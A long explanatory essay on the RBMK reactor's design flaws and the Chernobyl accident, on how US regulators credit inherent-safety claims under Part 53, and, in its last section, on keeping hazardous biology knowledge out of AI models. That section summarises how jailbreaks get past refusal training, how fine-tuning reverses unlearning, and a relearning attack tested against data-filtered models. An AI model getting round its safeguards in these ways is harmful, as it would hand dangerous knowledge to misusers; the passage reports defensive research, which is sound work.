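An RBMK core is a stack of graphite blocks 7 meters high and 11.8 meters across, with about 1,660 vertical tubes running through it. Each tube holds uranium fuel, which boils the water flowing up the tube into steam that drives the turbines. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, no other power reactors combine graphite with water cooling. When Soviet planners compared three reactor types for Chernobyl in 1967, the RBMK had the worst engineering and economic figures. They chose it two years later because its equipment was easier to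 obtain.

In an RBMK, graphite provides nearly all the moderation, or slowing of neutrons, so when the water boils, the reactor mainly loses a neutron absorber and the chain reaction gets stronger.

The size of this effect depends on what else in the core absorbs neutrons. A new core held about 240 fixed absorbers to offset the extra reactivity of fresh fuel, and these absorbed so many neutrons that losing the water made little difference. As the fuel burned, operators replaced the absorbers with more fuel, and the water's share of the absorption grew. Plutonium also built up in the fuel, which raised the void coefficient further.

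Calculations made after the accident gave a void coefficient of −1.3 × 10⁻⁴ for each percent of steam with fresh fuel, and +2.0 to +2.5 × 10⁻⁴ once the plant had settled into steady refueling. If all the water turns to steam, reactivity changes by −0.013 with fresh fuel and by +0.020 to +0.025 under steady refueling. A dollar of reactivity is about 0.0065 for fresh uranium and about 0.005 for fuel that contains plutonium, so these changes are about −2 dollars and +4 to +5 dollars.

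### What the designers calculated

The design documents wrongly gave a negative void coefficient for both new and partly burned cores. Shteynberg's commission, in its annex to the IAEA report, traces part of the error to the designers' analysis of a burst main pipe. The designers calculated that as the water thinned out, reactivity would rise to +2 dollars and then fall below zero once the tubes were empty. They concluded that the reactor would shut itself down, so did not study how to shut it down after a leak.

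Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, objected in Nuclear Engineering International (1995) that the calculation considered only the extreme states. Even if it had been right, the reactor would have had to pass through +2 dollars of reactivity to reach the safe state, and it would probably have destroyed itself on the way.

The designers also miscalculated the reactivity with all the water gone, which later calculations, in 1980, 1985 and 1987, put at about +5 dollars. Shteynberg's commission blames outdated computers and poor codes rather than any one faulty step. A reliable answer required a three-dimensional model of the neutrons and the boiling water together, and such models appeared only shortly before the accident. V. P. Volkov, who led research on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the reactor's physics, wrote that there had been too few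 experiments, that people had disregarded disagreements between methods, and that the designers had received incorrect calculation techniques.

Existing experiments correctly showed that the void coefficient became positive as absorbers were removed. Staff at Leningrad Unit 1 began measuring it in 1973. Their results implied that losing all the water would change reactivity by −0.22 dollars with 211 absorbers in the core and by +5.1 dollars with 32. At Chernobyl Units 1 and 2, the corresponding values reached +4.9 and +5.3 dollars with about 40 absorbers left. The measurements also showed that a rise in power could increase reactivity overall, even after allowing for the stabilizing effect of hotter fuel. Under Soviet rules from 1974, designers had to either avoid this or prove that the reactor was safe in spite of it, and they did neither.

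These measurements all came from reactors running above half power. Nobody had measured or calculated the coefficient at lower power, where its effect on stability was worse. At low power the tubes contain little steam, so a small rise in power changes the amount of steam much more than it does at high power.

Shteynberg's commission also says that the designers foresaw a large positive void coefficient in steady refueling and accepted it to get more energy from the fuel. This claim is hard to reconcile with the negative figure in the designers' own documents. In practice, each plant ran with whatever coefficient its core turned out to have.

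### Rods, margin and size

The control rods also had defects. A fully withdrawn rod took 18 seconds to reach the bottom of the core, because the water in its narrow channel slowed it. Most rods also had 4.5 meters of graphite below the absorber, which kept water from filling the space the absorber left as it moved up. When a rod was fully out, this graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water above and below it.

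As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the lower column of water. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so this added reactivity at the bottom of the core. At 0.4 meters a second, the graphite took about three seconds to replace the whole column.

The overall effect of a shutdown depended on how many rods were already partly in the core. Engineers expressed this as the operating reactivity margin, the equivalent number of standard rods inserted. In later calculations, a shutdown that began with a margin of 30 rods cut reactivity strongly. With a margin of 15, it removed less than a dollar of reactivity in the first six seconds, and with 7, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

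To get the margin, operators had to wait 10 to 15 minutes while a computer 50 meters from the control desk collected about 4,000 readings and calculated it. A low margin did not set off an alarm or an automatic shutdown. The operators had learned to use the margin to keep the power evenly spread, but nobody had told them that it also affected the void coefficient and determined whether an emergency shutdown would work.

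The core was so large that distant parts behaved almost like separate reactors. Depending on the core's state, a layer 0.7 to 2 meters high could sustain a chain reaction alone, so power could surge at the bottom while the rods reduced it at the top. Below 10 percent power, operators had to control the reactor using detectors outside the core, which were all at mid-height and could not show whether the power was concentrated at the top or the bottom.

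The same control rods set the power, spread it evenly, influenced the void coefficient and stopped the reactor, so Perrow would have called them a shared component. Pulling them out to set the power weakened their ability to stop the reactor.

### The night of the accident

The Chernobyl test was meant to show whether a turbine spinning down after a blackout could briefly power some of the pumps. The table follows the chronology in the IAEA report.

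| Time | Event | What the operators could have known |
|---|---|---|
| April 25, early morning | Operators cut the power to half. By 7:10 the margin was about 13 rods. | The rules required a shutdown at 15. The computer's figure was unreliable because it left out 12 rods, as the operators noted in their log. |
| 2 p.m. | They disconnected the emergency cooling for the test. The grid controller in Kiev then asked them to postpone it, and they resumed the power reduction nine hours later. | The chief engineer had authorized the disconnection, though not for so long. |
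| April 26, 12:28 a.m. | Power fell from 500 to 30 megawatts during a switch between control systems. Xenon built up, and operators withdrew rods to compensate. Power recovered only to 200 megawatts. | The test plan called for 700. No rule set a minimum, and the safety documents did not analyze low power. |
| 1:03 and 1:07 | Operators started two more pumps, so all eight were running. The faster flow left little steam in the core and the incoming water close to boiling. | No rule forbade running eight pumps, but the flow through some of them was over the limit. |
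| 1:22:30 | The margin was 6 to 8 rods. | Nobody in the control room had this figure. Staff at another plant calculated it after the accident. |
| 1:23:04 | The test began. Four pumps slowed, and the total flow fell by 10 to 15 percent in 35 seconds. | The instruments showed nothing that called for action. |
| 1:23:40 | An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. | The operators had every reason to expect it to stop the reactor. |

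Three seconds later, alarms showed that the power was too high and rising too fast. Heat broke up the fuel in the lower core and burst some of the tubes, which turned more water to steam and added more reactivity. The space around the core could vent the steam from only two broken tubes. The pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover, tore the other tubes and jammed the rods about halfway in.

Analysts have disagreed about what started the surge. *Reactivity calculations of the Chernobyl accident*, a 1988 conference paper, attributes it to the drop in pressure as the pumps slowed, combined with the positive void coefficient. But the paper relied mainly on the Soviet report of 1986, which did not mention the defect in the control rods. Shteynberg's commission found no rise in power before someone pressed the shutdown button. According to Dyatlov, the slower flow added only about 0.00024 of reactivity,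 roughly 5 cents, and the automatic controls compensated for it. The rods are therefore the more likely trigger, although the void coefficient made the surge far worse.

### Warnings

On November 30, 1975, a fuel tube at Leningrad Unit 1 was destroyed and radioactive material escaped. The historians Sheretyuk and Karpukhina call this accident a precursor to Chernobyl. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, but the reactor had also been running with a margin well below 15 rods. Digges reports in *The curious, secretive case of the Kursk II nuclear power plant* that the details are still classified.

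In 1976 a commission recommended a lower void coefficient, redesigned rods and a faster shutdown system. The authorities raised the share of uranium-235 in the fuel from 1.8 to 2 percent and added local automatic controls, but the void coefficient still approached +5 dollars as the richer fuel burned. They installed the faster shutdown system only after 1986. Operators at the other plants never learned the real cause of the accident.

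In late 1983, startup tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl Unit 4 showed that inserting the control rods could add reactivity. That December, the Kurchatov Institute warned what might happen if the power dropped to half, xenon reduced the reactivity margin and the operators then shut the reactor down. The institute thought it likely that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations". As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, engineers had described much of the Chernobyl accident before it happened.

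The chief designer wrote to the plants in 1984, proposing that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods. The plants did not add this limit to their operating rules, and it would not have been enough because it still allowed a margin of 3 to 5 rods. Dyatlov says that a new rod design was ready by the end of that year.

The IAEA's advisory group attributes the inaction to a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur. The institutions made this belief easier to maintain. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry in charge of the reactor's design. The plant's safety report was supposed to list every departure from the safety rules, but it listed none, so nobody had to compensate for them. Dyatlov writes that operators had also seen unexplained high-power alarms after earlier shutdowns and had dismissed them as false.

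### Operators or designers

Soviet officials told the IAEA in August 1986 that the main cause of the accident was "an extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the operators. The advisory group largely accepted this in its first report, INSAG-1. Some Soviet experts had already recognized that the reactor's design was at fault. Volkov blamed the control rods and the void coefficient in a letter on May 1, five days after the accident, and a group from the power ministry reached a similar conclusion by the end of the month.

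The 1992 revision, INSAG-7, withdrew several of the charges against the operators. It found that no rule had forbidden running below 700 megawatts or using eight pumps, and that disconnecting the emergency cooling had not affected the accident. INSAG-1 had also said that the reactor would have survived if the operators had not blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines. INSAG-7 concluded that this shutdown might well have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier, because it would have dropped the same rods.

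Shteynberg's commission also showed that the combination was not so improbable. If a reactor running at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods had automatically reduced power, xenon could have brought the margin below 15 rods in about an hour. A shutdown could then have had a similar result, even though the operators had broken no rule up to that point.

The advisory group still thought the operators had acted badly. They had let the margin fall too low, and when they could not reach the planned power, they had changed the test on the spot instead of stopping to think.

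Dyatlov, who had written the test program and was in charge that night, rejected even this. He had received a very large dose of radiation and spent almost four years in prison, so he had reasons to defend himself. He argued that the operators could not have made up for design errors they did not know about, and that they had received no warning signal that the reactor was in danger. He had chosen 700 megawatts only because he expected to test safety valves at the same time, and he believed the reactor could have exploded at that power too.

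He also estimated that a complete loss of water would add 0.025 to 0.030 of reactivity with a margin of 15 rods, and that letting the margin fall to 8 rods raised this by only about 0.0014. This is good evidence against the claim that the operators created the dangerous void coefficient, but it does not cover the other effect of the low margin, which was to leave the shutdown rods where they added reactivity when they first moved in. The operators can fairly be blamed for ignoring a limit and improvising a test, but neither the limit nor the test plan indicated that they were risking an explosion.

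### Repairs

After the accident, Soviet engineers modified the remaining RBMKs. The figures come from the IAEA report and the World Nuclear Association.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed absorbers in a core with burned fuel | Few or none | 80–90 |
| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Normal margin | 26–30 rods | 43–48 rods |
| Margin that requires a shutdown | 15 rods | 30 rods |
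| Reactivity added if all the water turns to steam | About 5 dollars | About 1 dollar |
| Time for the rods to enter fully | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Separate fast shutdown system | None | 24 rods that remove over 2 dollars in under 2.5 seconds |
| Lowest power for steady operation | No limit | 700 megawatts |

The new absorbers compete with the water for neutrons, as the original ones did in a fresh core, and the richer fuel makes up for the neutrons they absorb. Engineers also lengthened the absorbing section of the rods and removed the column of water beneath them. Afanasieva, Burlakov and colleagues (1993), who measured the modified reactors, concluded that another accident of the same type was impossible. Their conclusion is plausible for the same sequence of events, because the rods no longer add reactivity and the void effect is much smaller.

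The modified reactors still depend on active protection. If all the water is lost, the fast rods must remove more reactivity than the steam adds, and do so in time. The IAEA's advisory group warned that the safety gain from the richer fuel would shrink if plants used it to run each load for longer, because more plutonium would build up. The wish to get more energy from the fuel had also helped to create the original problem.

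Changing the spacing of the graphite would be a more thorough solution, but designers can do that only in a new reactor. Russia considered replacing the old Leningrad units with the MKER-1000, a successor with a different spacing.

### The same ignorance with a negative coefficient

Suppose that faulty rods add half a dollar of reactivity to a core. If losing all the water would add 5 dollars, as in Unit 4, then turning another tenth of the water to steam brings the total to one dollar, and the power runs away. If losing all the water would instead remove 2 dollars, as in an RBMK with fresh fuel, the power rises until another quarter of the water has turned to steam, which cancels the effect of the rods. The operators would see an alarming surge after pressing the shutdown button, but the reactor would probably survive. This calculation treats the steam's effect as proportional to its volume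 and ignores feedback from the fuel.

Even if the designers had made the same mistakes about the rods, the low-power behavior and the margin, a negative void coefficient would have limited the damage from all of them. According to the 1988 conference paper, a reactor that uses water to slow its neutrons, and has no excess water, cannot go through this sequence.

A negative void coefficient has a drawback of its own, because a sudden rise in pressure can collapse the steam and add reactivity.

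The modifications also made the RBMK easier to analyze. Abagyan's group compared three computer models of the first seconds of the accident, built by different Soviet institutes. One predicted a peak of 3.5 times the initial power, another about 9 times and the third about 80 times. None of them reproduced the alarms that went off three seconds after the operator pressed the button. When the researchers ran the models from the same starting conditions with the modified reactor's characteristics, all three showed it shutting down quickly.

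## What regulators let designers claim for inherent safety

The designers of the RBMK wrote that its void coefficient was negative, and no regulator made them prove it. When a company applies for a reactor license today, the regulator has to decide how much evidence to require for such a claim and, if it accepts the claim, what the company may leave out of the plant.

A safety analysis "credits" a feature when its result depends on that feature working. If analysts assume that a pump has failed, the pump gets no credit, even if it would probably have run. Designers want credit because a credited feature can replace something expensive.

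| Claim | What the plant may then do without |
|---|---|
| The coolant circulates without pumps | Backup generators built to nuclear safety standards |
| The fuel's coating holds in the radioactive material | A pressure-tight containment building and its regular leak tests |
| Nobody has to act to limit an accident | Operators whom the regulator examines and licenses individually |
| No credible accident gives the neighbors a large dose | Evacuation plans for the surrounding area |

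NuScale, an American company, persuaded the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that its small water-cooled reactor could cool itself without safety-grade electricity, and the NRC approved the design in 2020. If the company's safety analysis relies on a piece of equipment, the company must buy it to higher standards, keep testing it, and act when it drifts outside its limits.

### From a list of events to a credited feature

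Many American developers of reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant follow the Licensing Modernization method. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, published it in 2019 as NEI 18-04, and the NRC endorsed it in 2020. It has four main steps:

1. Analysts use a probabilistic risk assessment to list event sequences. For each one they estimate how often it would happen and what radiation dose it would give someone at the edge of the site over 30 days.
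2. They compare each sequence with a target that allows larger doses for rarer events.
3. They work out which safety functions keep the plant within the target, and choose equipment to perform them. That equipment becomes "safety-related". They then recalculate the accidents on the assumption that only safety-related equipment works, and the dose has to stay below 25 rem.
4. A panel of the company's engineers judges whether the plant has enough defense in depth and adds measures where it does not.

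An average American receives a radiation dose of about 0.6 rem a year, and several hundred rem in a short time can kill. The target allows 1 rem for a sequence expected once in 100 years, 25 rem for one in 10,000 years, and 750 rem for one in 2 million years, with straight lines between these points on a logarithmic chart. Analysts set aside rarer sequences after checking that the consequences do not become much worse just beyond the cutoff.

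The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, lists the four resulting classes of equipment. The highest class is safety-related equipment. The second is equipment that is not safety-related but still needs special treatment, such as extra testing. The two lowest classes need no special treatment.

A made-up example shows how much a credited feature can matter. Suppose the pumps of a fast reactor stop once in ten years, and the control rods then fail to drop one time in a thousand. Both failures happen together once in 10,000 years. If the core then melts and the dose at the site boundary is 500 rem, that is 20 times the plant's limit of 25 rem.

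The designers might claim that the core's natural feedback would shut down the reaction anyway. If they run 200 computer simulations and the feedback works in all of them, this shows only that it fails less than about 1.5 percent of the time, as with the gas-cooled reactor simulations. The core could then melt as often as once in about 670,000 years. The dose limit at that frequency is about 370 rem, so 500 rem is still too high. About 320 runs without a failure would bring the sequence within the target.

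The designers could finish the extra runs in a few days, but a regulator should not be satisfied with them, because they would all share any error in the model's value for how the fuel assemblies bend. Under the method, analysts state the uncertainty in each frequency and dose, and consider a sequence in both categories if its range crosses a boundary. This accounts for uncertainty in the numbers but not for sequences missing from the list. Only the panel's review of defense in depth covers those, and the panel works for the applicant, so its conclusions have no independent check until the NRC reviews them.

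### Fuel as the containment, and smaller emergency zones

The NRC uses the term "functional containment" for a set of barriers that together limit the release of radioactive material to the level required of a containment building. Its commissioners accepted this approach in 2018 for reactors that do not use ordinary water.

The strongest evidence concerns coated fuel particles like those in China's HTR-PM. Idaho National Laboratory irradiated about 300,000 American-made particles for nearly three years, and none of their coatings failed completely. Statistically, fewer than about one in 100,000 should fail under those conditions, so a fuel ball with 12,000 particles would have at most about a one in eight chance of containing a broken one. Each particle holds so little radioactive material that scattered failures cause a small leak, whereas a cracked building can release everything inside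 it.

In 2020 the NRC accepted an industry report based on these tests, but only for particles whose dimensions and densities fall within the tested ranges. The credit therefore depends on a factory making billions of particles to the same standard. That is a procedural safeguard, though inspectors can check it before the fuel reaches a reactor.

Designers of sodium-cooled reactors need a different argument, because the metal fuel does not retain gases once its cladding breaks. TerraPower's Natrium, planned for Kemmerer, Wyoming, relies on the cladding, the sodium and low-leakage enclosures to contain radioactive material. Sodium binds iodine and cesium well, but xenon and krypton pass through it.

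Emergency planning can also depend on these dose calculations. Large American reactors have a planning zone with a radius of about ten miles, in which officials prepare to shelter or evacuate people. Since the end of 2023, NRC rules have let applicants for small and non-water-cooled reactors calculate the size of the zone. The zone covers the area where a credible accident could give people more than 1 rem in four days and where they would need prompt protection. If that area lies inside the site fence, the NRC does not require an emergency plan for the surrounding community. A zone with a quarter-mile radius would cover 0.2 square miles, compared with 314 for a ten-mile radius.

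A ten-mile zone would be hard to justify for a reactor with a small inventory. But one commissioner, Jeff Baran, voted against the rule, and the Union of Concerned Scientists opposed it. They regarded emergency planning as a separate layer of defense that should not disappear because of a calculation. If analysts underestimate a release, the same mistake leaves the plant without either a containment building or an evacuation plan. Defense in depth should protect against this kind of common-cause failure. A modest zone that does not depend on the calculation would answer the objection at low cost.

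### Two applications

In March 2020 the California company Oklo applied to build the Aurora, a fast reactor with metal fuel, at Idaho National Laboratory. The reactor would have produced 4 megawatts of heat, about a fifteenth as much as EBR-II. An hour after shutdown, a reactor of that size gives off about 40 kilowatts of heat, which could plausibly escape through its walls without a pump.

Oklo argued that no possible accident would be worse than its single "maximum credible accident", and that even this one would do so little harm that little or none of the equipment needed to be safety-related. The NRC staff began by asking how Oklo had chosen that accident and classified the equipment. After 22 months they still lacked enough information, and the agency denied the application in January 2022. The staff did not conclude that the reactor was dangerous, and Oklo remained free to apply again.

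A bounding argument works only if somebody shows that nothing exceeds the bound. The EBR-II staff could show this for a loss of heat removal by stopping all heat removal. Oklo's case was harder to make because its single bound covered every kind of accident.

Kairos Power, also from California, asked regulators for less while giving them more information. Its Hermes test reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is to produce 35 megawatts of heat. It uses coated fuel in balls, cooled by a molten fluoride salt. The salt leaves the core at about 650 °C and does not boil until about 1,430 °C, so the reactor runs at close to atmospheric pressure. The salt also absorbs some of the radioactive material that escapes from the fuel.

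Kairos used a bounding accident too, with a deliberately unrealistic release, but it also listed other events and compared their doses with the bound. It classified the vessel, the shutdown system and a passive heat-removal system as safety-related. In December 2023 the NRC issued a construction permit for Hermes without requiring a pressure-tight containment building, because it accepted the fuel and salt as a functional containment.

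The permit lets Kairos build the reactor, but Kairos needs a separate license to operate it. It must also complete research listed in its application, including laboratory tests of the fuel pebbles, tests of metals at high temperature and validation of its computer codes. The NRC credited the inherent features for construction and left part of the proof for later. The comparison is not entirely fair to Oklo, because Hermes is a test reactor and Oklo wanted permission to build and operate a commercial one in a single step.

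Kairos started pouring safety-related concrete for Hermes in May 2025. That August, the Tennessee Valley Authority agreed to buy up to 50 megawatts of electricity from Hermes 2, the successor to Hermes. Oklo broke ground in September 2025 on a much larger Aurora in Idaho, designed to produce 75 megawatts of electricity. Oklo chose to have the Department of Energy (DOE) authorize the Idaho reactor through a pilot program, without an NRC license at the outset. In January 2026, it announced an agreement with Meta to develop reactors in Ohio.

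The NRC has since made this kind of route more useful. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), carrying the agency's October 22 announcement, describes a rule that lets applicants for commercial licenses use analyses and test data from DOE and Department of War demonstration reactors. Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. This condition is important for inherent features because the feedback in a small core can weaken or reverse in a larger one.

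### What Part 53 requires

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would work for any type of reactor. The NRC published them as Part 53 of its regulations on March 30, 2026, and they took effect on April 29. Part 53 sets limits on harm and leaves applicants to propose how to meet them, whereas the older rules in Part 50 specify which barriers and systems a water-cooled reactor must have.

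The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Provisions* for the new Part 53 define "design features" as active and passive equipment and "the inherent characteristics" of that equipment that help limit radiation doses. They also define defense in depth as two or more independent and redundant layers, with no exclusive reliance on any one.

Section 53.250 turns that definition into a requirement. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense in depth* (2026), every plant must have measures that compensate for uncertainty in its safety analysis. These must cover four sources of uncertainty:

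- the state of knowledge and modeling capabilities
- how well barriers would limit a release
- the reliability of equipment and people
- the effectiveness of procedures and programs

The last paragraph bars the analysis from relying exclusively on one "engineered design feature, human action, or programmatic control, no matter how robust". The restriction applies to all the events the plant is licensed for except design-basis accidents, the postulated accidents that designers use to specify safety-related equipment.

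The paragraph does not mention inherent characteristics, so a designer might ask whether a negative void coefficient could be the plant's only protection. Several organizations raised this question before the rule was final. NRC (2026) gives the agency's answers to 915 comments from 152 submissions.

The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted the NRC to delete section 53.250 or reduce its last paragraph to a statement that extra margin and redundant layers "may" be used. It called the section prescriptive and argued that the NRC should not apply fixed rules where risk analysis shows they are unnecessary. It also wanted clearer criteria for crediting inherent characteristics and functional containment. The Stakeholder Consensus Working Group wanted to remove the section's last two paragraphs because the first paragraph already requires designers to compensate for uncertainty. It asked the NRC to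 state that designers could rely on inherent features for defense in depth.

Edwin Lyman's organization, the Union of Concerned Scientists, supported the section and wanted to extend its last paragraph to design-basis accidents. It also argued that designers should not rely solely on an inherent characteristic to prevent or limit an accident unless tests showed it to be at least as reliable as engineered safety equipment.

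The NRC kept the section but added the word "exclusively", so a plant can depend mainly on one feature as long as something else also contributes. The agency explained that Part 50 builds in defense in depth by prescribing layers of protection. Without an equivalent requirement in Part 53, an applicant could propose measures that only prevent accidents or only limit them. The NRC refused to extend the rule to design-basis accidents because they have a narrower purpose in Part 53.

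The NRC replied that the term "engineered design feature" does not prevent designers from crediting inherent characteristics. It said it agreed with limiting the credit as the Union of Concerned Scientists had proposed, but it did not add the proposed test to the rule. Instead, it pointed to the general duty to address uncertainty and to section 53.440(a), which requires designers to demonstrate every design feature, including any inherent characteristic they credit, "by analysis, appropriate test programs, prototype testing, operating experience, or a combination thereof".

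An inherent characteristic cannot be the only protection for the whole plant, because the definition of defense in depth calls for at least two layers. It may be enough for a particular event sequence if the designers have good evidence and something else protects against the other sequences. The main weakness is the word "or", which would allow analysis alone, whereas the Union of Concerned Scientists asked for proof by testing. Analysis alone does not prove that a design is safe, since the designers of the RBMK had an analysis too. NRC reviewers can still insist on tests, but an applicant can argue that the rule does not require them.

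The NRC also rejected a request to rely more on bounding calculations. It accepts them to inform judgments about defense in depth, but not as the whole risk analysis, because very pessimistic assumptions can hide which parts of a design matter most. This is reasonable for a plant with many interacting systems, but for a small reactor whose worst case is mild, it may require the company to do much more analysis than the hazard warrants. The agency made a partial concession in the final rule by allowing systematic methods other than a probabilistic risk assessment.

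Credit can also change staffing. Part 53 distinguishes plants that need people to limit an accident from "self-reliant" plants that do not. Operators at a self-reliant plant can work under a general license, with the company training and examining them under an approved program.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation says in its safety assessment principles that designers should aim for an inherently safe nuclear plant, as far as the plant's purpose allows. It ranks protective measures from passive ones, through automatic and manually started equipment, to administrative controls. British law also requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so inspectors can ask why a company did not choose a safer option. Under Part 53, an American designer whose plant meets the limits generally does not have to explain why a hazard remains. The British approach is closer to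 Kletz's, but it leaves more to the inspector's judgment and gives companies less certainty about what will be enough.

### The proposals of 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and speed up licensing. The agency published its largest reactor proposal on July 16, 2026. The proposal runs to just over 550 pages, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*. One part would change who checks the computer models behind a safety analysis.

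A company that operates a reactor can make some changes without asking the NRC, but it usually needs a license amendment to change a method of analysis described in its safety report. The exceptions are mainly methods that the NRC has already approved for that use and changes whose results are conservative or essentially the same. When the NRC wrote this rule in 1999, it wanted to allow companies "only a small degree of flexibility" where new results would be less conservative.

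Under the proposal, a company could change a method without prior review if the NRC had approved its program of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification for that method. The new version would also have to meet the program's credibility criteria. Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, validation compares the results with measurements, and uncertainty quantification estimates how wrong the results could be. The program would be voluntary.

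The agency argues that the present rule discourages companies from replacing old methods with better ones, since each replacement requires a new application. It sees the greatest benefit for new reactor types, which start with little data and whose models could be updated as measurements come in. It also cites a similar shift at the US Food and Drug Administration.

The argument has merit, because the errors in the RBMK calculations lasted for years after measurements had contradicted them. A program that required the designers to explain each mismatch, as the EBR-II staff did, would have been a large improvement. But the people running the program would also have a stake in its results. The Soviet models of the Chernobyl accident disagreed so widely that nobody could rely on any of them, and if there had been only one model, nobody would have seen that it was unreliable. For inherent features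 with few supporting measurements, the NRC could require an independent calculation whenever a new method reduces the calculated margin and still keep most of the benefit of its proposal.

Other parts of the July proposal also affect what designers can claim:

- Companies could use a risk assessment to show that a change to a plant increases risk only minimally, provided that the assessment covers the change and that defense in depth and safety margins remain.
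- Applicants would no longer have to analyze the ejection or dropping of a control rod, and could propose a different accident to test how their reactor controls its power.
- Developers could put reactors in more densely populated areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it.

Dropping the rod-ejection requirement makes sense for a sodium-cooled reactor, which has no high pressure to expel a rod. It makes less sense for a pressurized gas-cooled reactor, where the sudden loss of control rods can cause a large surge in power despite negative feedback. Much would depend on the accident the applicant proposed to analyze instead. The change in siting is a greater concern for inherent safety, since distance protects people whatever the cause of a release.

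The NRC expects the whole proposal to save the industry and the agency $1.86 billion before discounting. A separate proposal in September would make licensing control-room staff more flexible, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026).

In the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, its president, Judi Greenwald, welcomed many of the changes but wanted "guardrails" to protect the public and the environment. The Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes nuclear power, also asked the NRC to publish what its staff sends to the commissioners and how the commissioners vote. Publishing the staff's advice would let outsiders see whether experts had objected to a claim before the agency credited it.

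Eleven state attorneys general went further and asked the NRC to withdraw the July proposal. Their *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026) objected to a 45-day comment period for a rule of this size while the agency had more than two dozen rulemakings under way. They also pointed out that the NRC was revising Part 53 only months after issuing it. Illinois, which gets over half of its electricity from nuclear plants, added that it supports modernization and new reactors but wants independent oversight to continue. In October, the NRC called its newly finished rule on demonstration reactors the first major reactor rule completed under the president's order, so the July proposal was still pending then.

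One of the NRC's replies to comments on Part 53 may already need revising. A commenter had suggested that a group of experts search for serious accidents outside the usual list. The NRC answered that this was beyond the scope of the rule, but that its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would review new applications and could point out overlooked accident sequences. In November 2026 the agency issued a rule that narrows the committee's work. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on first-of-a-kind designs, emerging safety issues and other matters where its expertise is most useful.

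A new type of reactor with untested inherent features should still get a full review, but later copies may not, even if they are larger or use different fuel. Tests of later RBMK units revealed the defect in the reactor's control rods about ten years after the first unit started.

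## Keeping dangerous capabilities out of AI models

Trevor Kletz asked whether the Bhopal plant needed its tank of methyl isocyanate. Developers can similarly ask whether an AI model needs to be able to explain how to make a virus more infectious. No prompt can get that explanation from a model that never learned it, so developers don't have to train the model to refuse and then keep checking that the refusals hold.

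Ziosi and colleagues write that removing dangerous material from a model's training data resembles inherently safe design, the first step in ISO/IEC's order of preference, because it acts early in the model's life. But they find the comparison imperfect, because developers seem able to keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects but not from picking up simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Someone choosing safeguards by that order therefore can't assume that the first one will work best.

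### Refusal, unlearning and filtering

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, often billions of numbers. In pretraining, developers run a vast amount of text through the model and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). They then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples.

Refusal training fine-tunes a model to decline dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge stays in the model's parameters, and users can often reach it with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the refusals. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

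Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to damage a model's knowledge of one subject. A common method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal signals when it processes text on that subject but preserves them for other text. Ziosi and colleagues report that such methods suppress a capability in most situations, but that attackers can restore it with clever prompts or more fine-tuning. They worry that developers will trust this reversible safeguard and release a model they should have held back.

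Data filtering removes dangerous text before pretraining, so the model never learns from it. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer can't recall the copies, and anyone who has one can fine-tune it on any text. A model is tamper-resistant to the extent that its safeguards survive such fine-tuning.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without hazardous biology. Their filter has three steps:

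1. A computer searches every document for terms from a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to need a closer look, and go straight into the training set.
2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labeled examples, scores the remaining documents. The team discards those that score above a threshold. This step can tell a paper on enhancing a pathogen from a hospital leaflet that happens to use the same words.
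3. The team replaces the discarded text with documents that the blocklist flagged and the classifier cleared, so that the model still reads plenty of science.

The strictest version skips the last two steps and drops everything the blocklist flags, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. Even the full procedure uses less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. One question asks which mutations appeared when bird flu spread through the air between mammals. A model can score 46 percent by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a harder version, in which the model never sees the choices side by side, the filtered models did no better than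 chance. But they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. The filtered models still resisted relearning it, although a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU, but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

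The attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors, which anyone could rent cheaply. O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect attackers to be limited more by the shortage of good text than by computing power. Making the WMDP tests and texts cost over $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching the models false biology on top of filtering, but this added little protection and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because it familiarized them with the subject's vocabulary.

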